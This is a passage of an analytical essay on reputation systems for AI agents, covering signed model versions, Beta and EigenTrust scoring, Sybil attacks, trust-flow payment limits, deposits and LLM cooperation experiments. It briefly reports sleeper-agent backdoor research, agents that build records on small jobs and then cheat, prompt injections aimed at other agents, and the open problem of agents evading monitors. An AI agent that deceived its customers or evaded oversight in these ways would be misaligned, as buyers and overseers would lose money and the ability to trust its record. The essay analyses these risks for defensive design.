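**One option is to attach the record to a signed version.** Each configuration gets a cryptographic fingerprint, and customers rate that exact version. Hu and colleagues support the technique. In their own alternative, any change to the configuration triggers a new evaluation and a "reputation reset". Because a reset requires an existing reputation, this seems inconsistent with the claim that reputation is inapplicable.

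Deciding what counts as a change is difficult, and the paper describes it as an open problem. If a change in memory counts, a payments agent that remembers its work becomes a new version after every job, and no version has a track record. If changes to memory are excluded, the signature would miss the kind of change that *Layered Mutability* found.

Operators also cannot always confirm which model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offered dated version names, and five documented a way to stay on a fixed version. Only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluations. DeepSeek, for instance, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several models since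 May 2024. An operator's signature on that name would have stayed valid each time the model changed. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines can give stronger evidence by signing a fingerprint of the model file.

A reputation system could reset or discount an agent's record after the agent changes. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a version change should cancel earlier evidence and require the agent to prove itself again. In the worked example, the importer would then see 70 successes in 100 jobs.

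But a full reset discards 900 jobs the importer could probably still learn from. It also erases bad records. If a payments agent has lost its customers' money, its operator could change one line of the instructions and get a clean record without changing the agent's name. In the *Tempting the Agent* (2026) model, an agent that takes a new identity loses the depth of its track record as well as its score, but an operator with a terrible record gives up little of value.

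It would be better to give the old version's results less weight, keep them visible under the operator's name, and measure what the change did. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) sets out a way to measure this by comparing the agent's behaviour before and after a model change, using the agent's own account, an independent model's judgement, and known correct answers. Known answers are the most convincing of these for payments. If the operator in the example had first tried the new model on 100 old invoices, it would probably have seen the drop before any customer did.

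An agent's record can be treated as a reliability statistic, like the failure rate of a brand of smoke alarm, which is worth knowing even though the alarm has no inner self. Hu and colleagues anticipate this reply by separating reputation that supports trust in someone's commitments from reputation that only predicts regularities. They consider the first impossible for agents and the second "degraded" by updates, drift and detachable memory. But a degraded forecast can still be better than none, and the evidence on consistency suggests that records of unchanged agents predict their average behavior quite well.

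Two of the four features even help with prediction. A model whose weights stay fixed does not learn bad behavior during deployment. If a thousand copies of an agent share one configuration, each copy's results are evidence about all the others.

The reply also avoids an argument about what an agent is. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes almost the opposite view from Hu and colleagues and holds that an agent consists of its identity, memory and code, and so survives a change of model. The importer does not need to settle this, because the agent in the example now succeeds 70% of the time whether or not it is still "the same".

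A better objection, from Hu and colleagues, is that a record may be an unfair sample. An agent could complete thousands of tiny jobs within hours and then cheat on a large one. They also cite experiments on "sleeper agents", in which researchers trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and the hidden behaviour survived later safety training. They conclude that an agent's score is "systematically misleading" and not just noisy. That would be true of an agent that behaves differently when the stakes rise, but the experiments show only that such behaviour is possible and don't measure how common it is. The importer can partly protect itself by ignoring jobs much smaller than its own.

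The paper answers other objections more convincingly. It argues that even if models are becoming more stable, an operator can still replace a stable model. It also argues that if future agents learn from experience, their behaviour will shift all the time. People change too, but nobody can copy a person, reset them to an earlier state or secretly replace them under the same name. A ten-year-old name is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a person.

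### Limits and monitoring instead of reputation

Hu and colleagues would rather make reputation unnecessary. They write that agents "should not be trusted—they should be watched". They want systems that bind an agent's identity to its configuration, check its actions against a declared specification in real time, and automatically restrict or stop the agent when it departs from that specification. For the importer, this might mean a cap on each payment, a block on new account numbers until a person approves them, and an automatic halt if the agent starts behaving oddly. The paper presents this as a change of direction, not a finished design. It leaves open how to stop agents from learning to evade the monitors and how insurers would price the remaining risk.

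Such controls protect better against rare disasters, which even 900 clean jobs cannot rule out. They help less in choosing between two agents. A $5,000 cap limits what the importer can lose on one payment, but both candidates could accept the cap, and one of them might still pay half the suppliers late. Monitoring also depends partly on past conduct, because a system that looks for odd behaviour needs a record of how the agent normally behaves.

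## How can a score be computed from a record?

The most obvious score is the share of jobs that went well, but it can overrate agents with short records. A payments agent that has done three jobs without a failure would score 100%, higher than one with 95 successes in 100 jobs, although there is far less evidence about it. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a correction that at least one current system for AI agents still uses.

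### The Beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail treat each job as a success or a failure and suppose that the agent has some unknown success rate. Before the agent has done any jobs, every rate between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After *r* successes and *s* failures, some rates are more plausible than others, and a curve called a beta distribution describes how plausible each one is. The score is the average of that distribution:

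score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

One way to compute a score is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then divide the successes by the total. The addition changes the score a lot for a short record and very little for a long one. Three successes and no failures give 4/5, or 0.80, while 95 successes and 5 failures give 96/102, or 0.941, so the longer record scores higher.

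An agent with no record scores 0.5, which may be too low. If a typical payments agent succeeds 95% of the time, the system could instead start every agent with 19 imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. But then the agent with three successes and no failures scores 0.957, higher than the 0.950 of the agent with 95 successes in 100. A high starting score also rewards whitewashing, because an operator whose agent has fallen to 0.80 could register it under a new name and begin again at 0.95. Starting at 0.5 removes most of that incentive, but it also gives honest newcomers a low score.

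The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Jøsang and Ismail's example, with seven successes and one failure, gives 0.80, the same as three successes and no failures. A buyer therefore also needs to see the number of jobs.

The method can weight jobs by their value. Suppose an operator's agent completes 300 payments of $10 and then steals $20,000. If every payment counts equally, the agent scores 0.997 before the theft and 0.993 after it. If every $1,000 counts as one job, the 300 small payments add up to only three successes, and the agent scores 0.80 before the theft and 0.16 after it. This partly addresses Hu and colleagues' concern about records built on tiny jobs.

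### Forgetting old jobs

An agent's success rate may change, for instance when its operator replaces the model. Jøsang and Ismail account for this by multiplying the old totals by a forgetting factor each time a new job comes in. With a factor of 0.9, the latest job counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 10, however long the record is.

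The score for a long perfect record therefore settles at 11/12, or 0.917. If the agent then fails five times in a row, its total for successes shrinks from 10 to 5.9, its total for failures grows to 4.1, and its score falls to 0.575. Without forgetting, an agent with 1,000 successes would still score 0.994 after the same five failures.

A forgetting factor would have quickly revealed the decline of the payments agent whose success rate fell from 98% to 70%. With a factor of 0.9, the agent's score would drop on average from about 0.90 to about 0.75 within ten jobs.

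But a score based on roughly the last ten jobs is noisy. Agents that succeed 98% and 95% of the time would average 0.90 and 0.875, but luck alone would typically move either score by 0.03 or 0.04. Serious failures also fade from the score quickly. An agent with a long perfect record could steal once, complete twenty more jobs, and be back up to 0.907. A system that discounts old jobs this quickly should probably keep serious failures on a separate list.

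### Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that lets agents look up a resource before using it and rate it afterwards. Resources include data sources, services, tools and other agents. Each rating includes a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight, which is 1 if the rater used the resource and 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. For users of the coding agent Claude Code, a small model can write the ratings automatically.

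Cairn modifies the Beta method in two ways. It forgets by the clock instead of by the job, so that a rating loses half its weight every three days. It also pulls scores based on thin evidence towards 0.5. If *n* is the total weight of the ratings after this decay and *μ* is the Beta score, then

confidence *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3)

composite score = *cμ* + (1 − *c*)/2

If a new agent's only rating is the worst possible one, its Beta score is 1/3 and its confidence is 1/4, so its composite score is 0.458. A single reviewer, whether malicious or friendly, can therefore have little effect on a new agent's score. Cairn returns the confidence along with the score so that a buyer can tell an unrated agent from a mediocre one.

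The importer would need to look at that confidence figure. An agent that gets one perfect rating a day never scores above about 0.72, because its old ratings fade almost as fast as new ones arrive. An agent that gets ten ratings a day and succeeds only 90% of the time scores about 0.86. The composite therefore depends on how many ratings an agent gets as well as how good they are. A three-day half-life may suit web services that change or break without notice, but it is a poor fit for a payments agent, because after a month a rating has about a thousandth of its original weight.

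Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method in a simulated community where some agents did bad work, lied about others, or both. They ran each test 100 times, using 5 instead of 3 as the constant in the confidence formula. When raters were honest, the final scores of unreliable agents were, on average, within 0.017 of their true success rates. The method also detected 95% of agents that behaved well for a while and then turned bad.

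Detection of bad agents depended heavily on how agents chose whom to hire. The measure was F1, which combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and equals 1 when both are 100%. F1 was 1.00 when agents hired at random, 0.94 when they favoured higher-rated agents without excluding the rest, and 0.07 when they hired only agents above a fixed score and confidence. Under this last rule, low-rated agents got no work, so nobody gathered the further ratings needed to identify them. The rule may still protect the buyers who use it, but it leaves the community with little evidence about the agents it excludes. To get that evidence, someone has to keep hiring doubtful agents, preferably for small jobs.

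The simulations also showed how the method fails. Slanderers who gave every other agent a zero did almost no harm while they were a minority. As they approached half of the community, the system began to wrongly flag nearly all the honest agents. Groups whose members praised one another escaped detection once they outnumbered everyone else. If new identities are free, an attacker can easily become the majority. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, so its protection depends on how hard it is to obtain thousands of keys.

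Chard and colleagues used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as their production case study. They sampled three comments from each of its 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model rate them, producing 14,966 ratings. The average rating was above 0.65 for 73% of the agents and below 0.35 for 10%. The model also flagged 18 comments that tried to slip instructions to other agents.

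An agent's average rating was almost uncorrelated with its upvotes (0.03) or its karma, Moltbook's own measure of standing (0.02). The researchers conclude that karma measures popularity and is almost unrelated to trustworthiness. Karma does seem to measure popularity, but the conclusion about trustworthiness depends on whether a model can judge that from three comments, and the faults of the low-rated agents were mostly weak reasoning and self-promotion. A second model largely agreed with the first (correlation 0.85), but both could share the same mistaken idea of a good comment. The ratings also don't cover any job that an agent did for someone.

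The study also shows how little a few ratings can change Cairn's score. Three ratings at half weight can move an agent's score no lower than 0.43 and no higher than 0.57, so the composite scores would show almost none of the wide spread in the ratings.

Looking an agent up by name is safer than searching Cairn for a good one. Chard and colleagues used 933 real ratings of tools and data sources to test whether searching with a task description would find the resource an agent had used for that task. The resource appeared in the first five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly bad, so a tool's absence from the results is no evidence that it is safe.

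### Weighting raters by their own standing

A system can resist floods of ratings from unknown accounts by giving more weight to raters with good reputations. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula for this, a good rating from a rater with 1,000 successes and no failures counts as 0.997 of a rating, one from a rater with five successes counts as 0.625, and one from a rater with no record counts as nothing. But if nobody has a record at the start, no rating ever counts, so the system has to give some raters weight from the beginning.

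*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a scoring method for file-sharing networks, where some users offered fake or infected files. For each other participant, a participant subtracts the number of bad dealings from the number of good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides its trust among the others in proportion to these results. A participant's global score is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it.

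That sounds circular, because every score depends on the other scores. But one can start with equal scores and recalculate until they stop changing. Suppose three payments agents sometimes hire one another, with these net counts of good dealings:

| Rater | About A | About B | About C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 1 |
| B | 10 | – | 0 |
| C | 0 | 50 | – |

A gives 80% of its trust to B and 20% to C. B gives all of its trust to A, and C gives all of its trust to B. The final scores must therefore satisfy

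*A* = *B*

*B* = 0.8*A* + *C*

*C* = 0.2*A*

The scores must also add up to 1, so A and B each get 0.455 and C gets 0.091. B has 54 good reports and A has 10, but they tie because 50 of B's reports come from C, whose own score is low. C could submit 5,000 reports about B and the scores would not change, since C can only divide its own score among the agents it reports on.

Suppose that B and C collude and praise only each other. A passes trust to them but gets none back, so its score shrinks to zero. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by choosing some participants to trust in advance and giving them a fixed share of the total in every round. If A is the only such participant and its share is 20%, A ends up with 0.20, B with 0.43 and C with 0.37. B and C still score higher than A, but only because A vouched for them. If A stops reporting good dealings with B or C, both fall to zero, however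 much they praise each other.

In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of participants belonged to a malicious group. Cairn's method failed at around half. EigenTrust can withstand a hostile majority because it starts from participants the attackers do not control. Kamvar and colleagues stress that these participants must all be outside any malicious group, but they leave open how to choose them.

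EigenTrust has other weaknesses as a score for agents. Its scores only rank participants against each other, so the importer could not read 0.455 as a success rate. It also treats an agent that disappointed its customers the same as one they have never dealt with. Finally, it assumes that participants that provide good service also give honest ratings, but a payments agent could serve its customers perfectly and still lie about its competitors.

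### A separate reputation for each topic

Weighting raters by a single score gives an agent's opinion the same weight on every topic. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026), a preprint from the company Robutler, replaces the single score with a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector's direction represents the agent's areas of expertise, and its length represents how much reputation the agent has built up.

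When one agent hires another, Seliuchenko's TrustFlow passes reputation from the first to the second according to the topic of the job. Suppose there are only two topics, and an agent has a reputation of 0.9 in medicine and 0.1 in finance. If it hires a payments agent, in one version of the method only the 0.1 in finance can pass to that agent. The real system uses vectors of 384 numbers instead of two, which a language model derives from text about the agents and their jobs. The system also turns a buyer's request into such a vector, so it can search for agents whose reputation matches the request.

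Seliuchenko tested the method on 50 agents in eight fields, counting how many of the top five agents for each of ten search requests worked in the right field. Without an attack, 78% did.

| Attack | Share in the right field | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two finance agents boost each other and flood well-connected agents, mostly in other fields, with calls | 78% | 0 points |
| Two medical agents do the same within medicine | 74% | −4 points |
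| A malicious agent passes reputation through a respectable one | 78% | 0 points |
| Five finance agents praise each other in a ring | 80% | +2 points |

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The test covered only 50 recommendations, five for each of ten requests, so the worst attack changed two of them. The measure also checks an agent's field and not its honesty, so a fraudulent medical agent at the top of a medical search would count as a correct result. Two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50 even after making more than twice as many calls as there were interactions with a known topic, which is more reassuring. But an attacker with thousands of fake agents would be a much harder test.

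Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation, a system of separate records in which every job would leave an entry listing the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check and any later dispute. They rank static analysis, which examines code without running it, as a weaker check than automated tests, and automated tests as weaker than review by an expert who tries to break the work. A "policy engine" would then use the records to decide which agent gets a job, how much money it must deposit, and how closely someone should check the result.

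In their example, the experienced debugging agent has also done ten security audits, which only automated scanners checked. The newer agent has done 30 audits, which experts checked, with a success rate of 85%. Suppose all ten of the first agent's audits passed. If every audit counts equally, the Beta formula gives the first agent 0.92 and the newer agent 0.83. If an audit checked by a scanner counts for only a fifth of one checked by an expert, the first agent's score drops to 0.75, below the newer agent's. The first agent ranks higher only if a scanner's check counts for more than about 0.38 of an expert's.

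Chishti and colleagues put the checks in order but don't say how to measure the distance between them. AgentReputation is a proposed framework, and the paper reports no implementation or test. Splitting the record also leaves less evidence in each part. For example, an agent with 900 payments might have only a dozen in yen.

### Why no neutral score can resist fake identities

Cairn's simulated community broke down when attackers outnumbered everyone else. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no nontrivial symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks, so a better symmetric formula would not have prevented the breakdown.

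A reputation function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are, so renaming the participants doesn't change their scores. A trivial function, such as one that gives everyone 0.5, resists Sybil attacks but is no use to the importer.

The proof uses a copy of the market. Suppose a careless payments agent, Dud, ranks below a good one, Ace. Dud's operator creates fake copies of Ace, Dud and every customer, and has them rate each other exactly as the real participants did. The records now contain two identical halves, and a symmetric function must score both the same way, so the fake Ace gets the same score as the real one. Dud's operator now owns an agent that ties for the top rank without having done any honest work.

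The theorem applies to the Beta score, to a plain average of ratings such as the one ERC-8004 can compute, and to EigenTrust without pre-trusted participants. It does not give the cost of an attack. Copying a market of 10,000 participants costs $1 million if each identity costs $100, but the attack becomes a practical problem if identities are almost free.

The theorem does not apply to a score that starts from a particular participant. The importer knows which bank and which freight company it has dealt with, and an attacker who creates a fake bank cannot add it to those past dealings. EigenTrust does something similar for the whole network when it starts from participants that its designers trust. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman goes further and says that a system must fully personalise its scores to be proof against Sybil attacks.

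One way to personalise a score is to treat trust as a limited flow. Suppose the importer is willing to risk $3,000 on the freight company's recommendations and $2,000 on the bank's. The freight company will vouch for a payments agent up to $1,000, and the bank up to $1,500, so at most $2,500 of trust can flow from the importer to the agent. If the agent's operator creates a thousand fake agents that vouch for one another for millions, the total is still $2,500, because any trust that reaches them has to pass through the same two links.

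Computing scores from one participant's viewpoint doesn't by itself prevent Sybil attacks. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths and flows resist these attacks, and *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter conditions for networks whose members do work for each other. Personal scores also have drawbacks for outsiders, since an agent has no single number to display to everyone and a new buyer with no connections learns nothing.

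### A limit on what a buyer can lose

AgentValve (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses this kind of flow to decide whether a payment may go ahead. It keeps a public network in which each agent trusts some others up to a certain amount of money. A buyer can pay an agent only if enough unused trust connects them. The payment reserves that trust so that no other payment can rely on it at the same time.

If the buyer's feedback is positive, AgentValve releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the agent, worth the amount of the payment. If the feedback is neutral, or the buyer gives none before the deadline, AgentValve only releases the trust. If the feedback is negative, AgentValve destroys the reserved trust along the whole route, which also reduces the influence of the intermediaries who vouched for the agent.

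Zhang and colleagues prove that the total money honest agents have at risk with dishonest ones at any moment cannot exceed the total trust on the links from the honest group to the dishonest group. In their test, they added up to 10,000 fake identities to networks based on Ethereum transactions and on synthetic data. Two simple scores that counted positive feedback from anyone would have let the attackers take 10,000 times as much as they could with one identity. Under AgentValve, the limit did not change. The proof already guarantees this, so the test mainly shows that the software follows the design.

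The network starts with a few "TrustRoots", which must be honest. A new agent can buy initial trust from one of them by paying a nonrefundable fee of the same amount. An operator who pays $500 for a new name can therefore cost buyers at most $500 at first, so whitewashing for a quick theft gains nothing.

The limit can grow quickly after that. If the importer can initially risk $500 on an agent, pays the full $500 and reports being satisfied, the new direct link raises the limit to $1,000. Each satisfactory payment of the full amount doubles the limit, so after five the importer could lose $16,000 on the sixth. The agent has to do real work to get that far, but a dishonest agent could do that work in order to steal the larger payment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they limit the amount at risk at any one time, not the total that buyers might lose over time. If buyers miss the deadline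 for reporting fraud, AgentValve restores the trust and the agent can cheat again.

Dishonest buyers can also leave false complaints, which destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage to a fixed multiple of what the attackers have paid honest agents, and the multiple depends on the maximum route length AgentValve allows. A buyer can still tie up other agents' trust by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass, which the paper leaves for future work.

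AgentValve's main practical weakness is that it blocks many honest payments when few agents are connected. On the 1,055-participant network based on Ethereum transactions, it could approve only 50 of 100 sample payments, even under the most generous route limits. For 44 of the 50 it blocked, no route could have carried the full amount. On denser synthetic networks, it approved nearly all payments under the same limits. Approving a payment over a direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is minor for a $5,000 transfer but significant for a task worth a few cents.

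AgentValve, like a payment cap, limits losses but does not help the importer choose between two agents. To choose, the importer still needs an estimate of each agent's success rate, ideally based on ratings from customers it has reason to trust.

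## Does the risk of losing a reputation change how agents behave?

A bad record can change conduct in two ways. The operator of a payments agent may expect to lose customers, and so pay for better checks or decide that a theft isn't worth it. Or the agent itself may act differently because it has information about its own record or somebody else's. Hu and colleagues doubt that a bad reputation can hurt a language-model agent, but their doubt applies only to the second way, since a bad reputation can certainly hurt an operator financially.

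### Cheap names and the treatment of newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the price of the item and a request not to leave a negative comment. The seller evidently valued a clean record. But when names are free, a seller can escape a bad record even more cheaply by starting again under a new name, which is called whitewashing, and the paper analyses how this affects a market.

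In the paper's model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Anyone can look up the history of play under each name.

If names are permanent, players can stay honest by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust arrangement is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time, and for newcomers to accept it. An established player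 who cheats and returns under a new name then has to go through this treatment again.

Newcomers who have done nothing wrong are penalized too, since nobody can tell them from returning offenders. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α) when mistakes are rare and the market is large. At α = 0.1 this is 0.947, against 1 with permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) gives a noticeably higher average payoff. To deter offences, established players must be better off than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from one offence, and that gap lowers the average.

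The 5% loss comes from a game in which a cheat gains only one extra round's income. Dues would need to be much larger for an operator who earns $2 a job and could steal $50. Dues can take many forms. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, for example, the newcomer sent a card first and hoped to get one back. A new payments agent might pay the importer's suppliers out of its own funds and collect the money afterwards.

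In this model, restricting newcomers to small jobs is a less efficient kind of dues than having them charge low fees, because the newcomer loses business that nobody else gains. A low fee benefits the customer. However, the model's players are all equally competent, and in a real market a small first job also helps the buyer find out whether an agent is any good.

An entry fee is an explicit form of dues, but a single fee rarely works for everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a given sum matters a hundred times as much to a poor player as to a wealthy one. The fee would have to exceed 100 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and coming back, but a poor player, who can expect to earn only 10 in total, would then never join.

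The paper's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks who is asking and issues each person at most one identifier for a given market. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside. Players can still use ordinary identifiers, but others refuse to cooperate with players who do. In the model, this restores full cooperation without revealing who anyone is. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, since one operator can create any number of agents. The intermediary would also have to stop a company from applying again through a subsidiary.

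### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

The time it takes to rebuild a reputation can matter more than the price of a new name. Here is a simplified example. An agent earns its operator 10 per period, and the operator values each period's income at 0.9 of the previous period's, so honest work from now on is worth 100 today. A new identity costs 1. If the operator steals, the agent earns nothing for *n* periods and then returns to its old income. Theft pays if the one-time gain exceeds

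100 − 100 × 0.9ⁿ + 1

The operator is tempted by any gain above 20 if recovery takes two periods, and by any gain above about 89 if it takes twenty. Raising the price of a name from 1 to 10 would add only 9 to either threshold. Fake ratings shorten the recovery, so a market also needs to make them expensive.

In this example the agent's income and the possible theft have nothing to do with each other. The model in *Tempting the Agent* connects them. An agent has a reputation level, which is its average rating, and a reputation maturity, which is the depth of the record behind that rating. Both run from 0 to 1, and both attract business. Each period the decision-maker, which the paper calls the agent but which would usually be its operator, either works honestly or steals and starts again from a weaker position. Theft pays when

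(θ − *d*)*v* − *k* + δ*V*(restart) > (*f* − *ad*)*v* − *c* + δ*V*(continue)

Here *v* is the money customers entrust to the agent this period, θ is the share it could steal, and *f* is its fee per dollar. A new start costs the operator *k*, and good service costs it *c*. The two *V* terms are the values of all future income after a theft and after honest work, and δ discounts them. The operator forfeits a deposit if it steals, where *d* is the deposit's size as a share of *v* and *a* is the cost of tying up each dollar of it for a period.

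A better reputation increases *v*, which gives the operator both more future income to lose and more money to steal today. The paper proves that either effect can be larger. If there is no deposit and reputations change very slowly, an extra dollar of business adds θ to the proceeds of theft and *f*/(1 − δ) to the value of honest work. With the paper's baseline values of θ = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06, and with δ = 0.9, those amounts are 70 cents and 60 cents, so theft becomes more tempting as the agent's reputation grows.

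The baseline also sets the cost of a new start at 0.05 and gives a new identity 0.01 on both scales. With these numbers, the paper's formula for slow-moving reputations gives a threshold at about 45% of the largest possible volume of business. Operators gain more from keeping an agent honest below that threshold and more from using it to steal above it. If δ is 0.95 instead, the value of an extra dollar of business to an honest agent's operator rises to $1.20, and theft never pays. The importer might therefore be most at risk from a well-regarded agent whose operator plans to leave the business soon.

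*Tempting the Agent* also solves the full model numerically on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 degrees of maturity, and measures the share of combinations in which theft is profitable. That share generally fell as the deposit grew and as future income counted for more. It was generally larger when a dishonest agent could keep its old name than when it had to start again. An agent that keeps its name also keeps its long history, so if each new rating has a weight of 0.1, a theft lowers the agent's rating by only a tenth.

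The paper concludes that forcing offenders to start again deters misconduct more strongly. But in an open market, the operator can usually keep the old name or take a new one, and will do whichever leaves it better off. A registry therefore cannot count on forcing offenders to start again unless it can remove a name or mark it as dishonest.

The simple formula closely matched the full solution when each new observation had a weight of 0.001, but matched it less closely as the weight rose to 0.2. The 45% threshold therefore applies only to reputations that change slowly. All the values are the researchers' assumptions, not measurements of real agents. Real agents may also rarely reach some of the combinations in which theft is profitable, so the share of such combinations isn't the share of agents that would steal.

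### Deposits and escrow

A forfeitable deposit makes theft less profitable, whatever happens to the agent's name. Blockchain projects call posting the deposit "staking" and forfeiting it "slashing". The formulas in *Tempting the Agent* give a rough estimate of how large the deposit would need to be. The table uses the baseline values again, with δ at 0.9 and a cost of 3 cents per period for each dollar deposited.

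| Share of the money an agent could steal | Deposit needed if the operator ignores future income | Deposit needed if the operator also values its reputation | Cost of the second deposit, as a share of honest fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% of volume | 8% of volume | 4% |
| 100% | 92% of volume | 51% of volume | 25% |

In the first row, reputation replaces most of the deposit. A payments agent is closer to the second row because it could steal nearly everything it handles. Its operator would have to lock up about half as much money as customers entrust to the agent, and would give up a quarter of its fees to do so, even if the agent never stole anything.

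A larger deposit may also lead honest agents to do worse work. The paper proves that if every operator stays honest, a larger deposit never increases the effort an operator puts into its service and may reduce it, because extra business becomes less profitable. A higher rating has the same effect, since a highly rated agent has less to gain from improving further, while a deeper record has the opposite effect.

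If tying up money costs more per period than 1 − δ, a larger deposit can make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-moving case, this never makes an honest agent dishonest, as long as honest work is still profitable after the cost of the deposit. The paper suggests paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses. However, owners may also mind losing such assets less.

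Unlike an entry fee, a deposit requires someone with authority to decide when a player forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick pointed out this problem in 2001, when they considered requiring a deposit for each new name.

Escrow also needs someone to judge the work, and it puts less of the provider's money at risk. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft Ethereum standard in which a client locks up the payment for a job and names an evaluator. After the provider submits its work and until the deadline, only the evaluator can release the payment or return it to the client.

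The provider deposits nothing of its own, so it can lose at most its payment for the job. That is little protection for an importer who pays a $2 fee and hands over $5,000 meant for a supplier. The draft sketches an add-on for jobs that involve the client's capital, such as converting one digital currency into another. The provider receives the capital when the client funds the job, and must deposit the converted money before it can submit its work. But if the provider kept the capital and never submitted anything, the draft's recovery steps would return only the service fee.

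Escrow also depends on an honest evaluator. The draft standard has no appeals, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily. The client may act as its own evaluator, so it could reject good work and take its payment back. The rejection might also hurt the provider's reputation, because the draft recommends turning job outcomes into feedback on ERC-8004.

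The *ERC-8183* draft suggests that evaluators of valuable jobs should have their own reputations or stakes. One contributor to its forum thread proposes that evaluators put up a forfeitable stake larger than what they could gain from corruption, and that they be assigned partly at random so that clients cannot pick a friendly evaluator. According to another post in the thread, an evaluator service on a test network requires no stake for now.

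### Why an agent might help a stranger

All of this affects the agent only through its operator, but an agent might also respond to reputation records directly. Its memory can be separated from it, so it may not recall what it did last week. A platform can still include the agent's record, or its partner's, in the instructions it reads before each decision.

Researchers usually study this as indirect reciprocity, in which one party helps another because third parties will then be more willing to help it. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains the standard model, which the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998. A donor can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Helping raises the donor's "image score" and refusing lowers it. Donors help only recipients whose scores are high enough.

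Suppose a donor knows a recipient's score with probability *q*. A good score is then worth about *qb* to the agent that earned it, and earning it costs *c*. Helping can hold its own against plain selfishness only if *qb* > *c*, or

*q* > *c*/*b*

If help costs $1 and is worth $2 to the recipient, donors must know the records of more than half the agents they meet. Agents that work across many platforms that don't share records could easily fall short of this.

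Even a well-informed market can fail under this rule, because an image score doesn't reflect the reason for a refusal. An agent that turns away a known thief is penalized as much as one that turns away an honest customer. Agents that help everyone, including thieves, avoid that penalty, and once there are enough of them, selfishness becomes advantageous again. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes later work showing that cooperation based on image scores also breaks down when agents sometimes fail to help by mistake. Theorists have since identified eight rules, known as the "leading eight", that can sustain cooperation despite such errors. Under all of them, an agent in good standing can refuse to help one in bad standing without losing its own standing. A reputation system for AI agents would therefore need to record whom an agent refused, as well as how often.

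### Experiments with language-model agents

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop such rules themselves. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in pairs, without knowing how many rounds there would be. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a favour directly. In each pair, the donor saw the recipient's resources and recent behaviour, then chose how much to give up. The recipient got twice that amount. After the last round, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations.

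Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the highest final scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish selfishness, and some took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. The GPT-4o agents became less and less trusting. In a variant where agents could pay to punish one another, scores rose further for Claude but did not improve for the other two models. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

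Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The variation among them is more useful, because it suggests that showing agents each other's records does not reliably produce cooperation. But all three models saw records, so the ranking doesn't show how much the records contributed.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of agents with and without a reputation system called RepuNet. In RepuNet, each agent keeps a written opinion of every agent it has dealt with, a score for that agent from −1 to 1, and an opinion of how others see it. After each encounter, it updates both opinions and decides whether to gossip about its partner and whether to deal with that partner again. The language model makes all these judgements without a fixed scoring formula.

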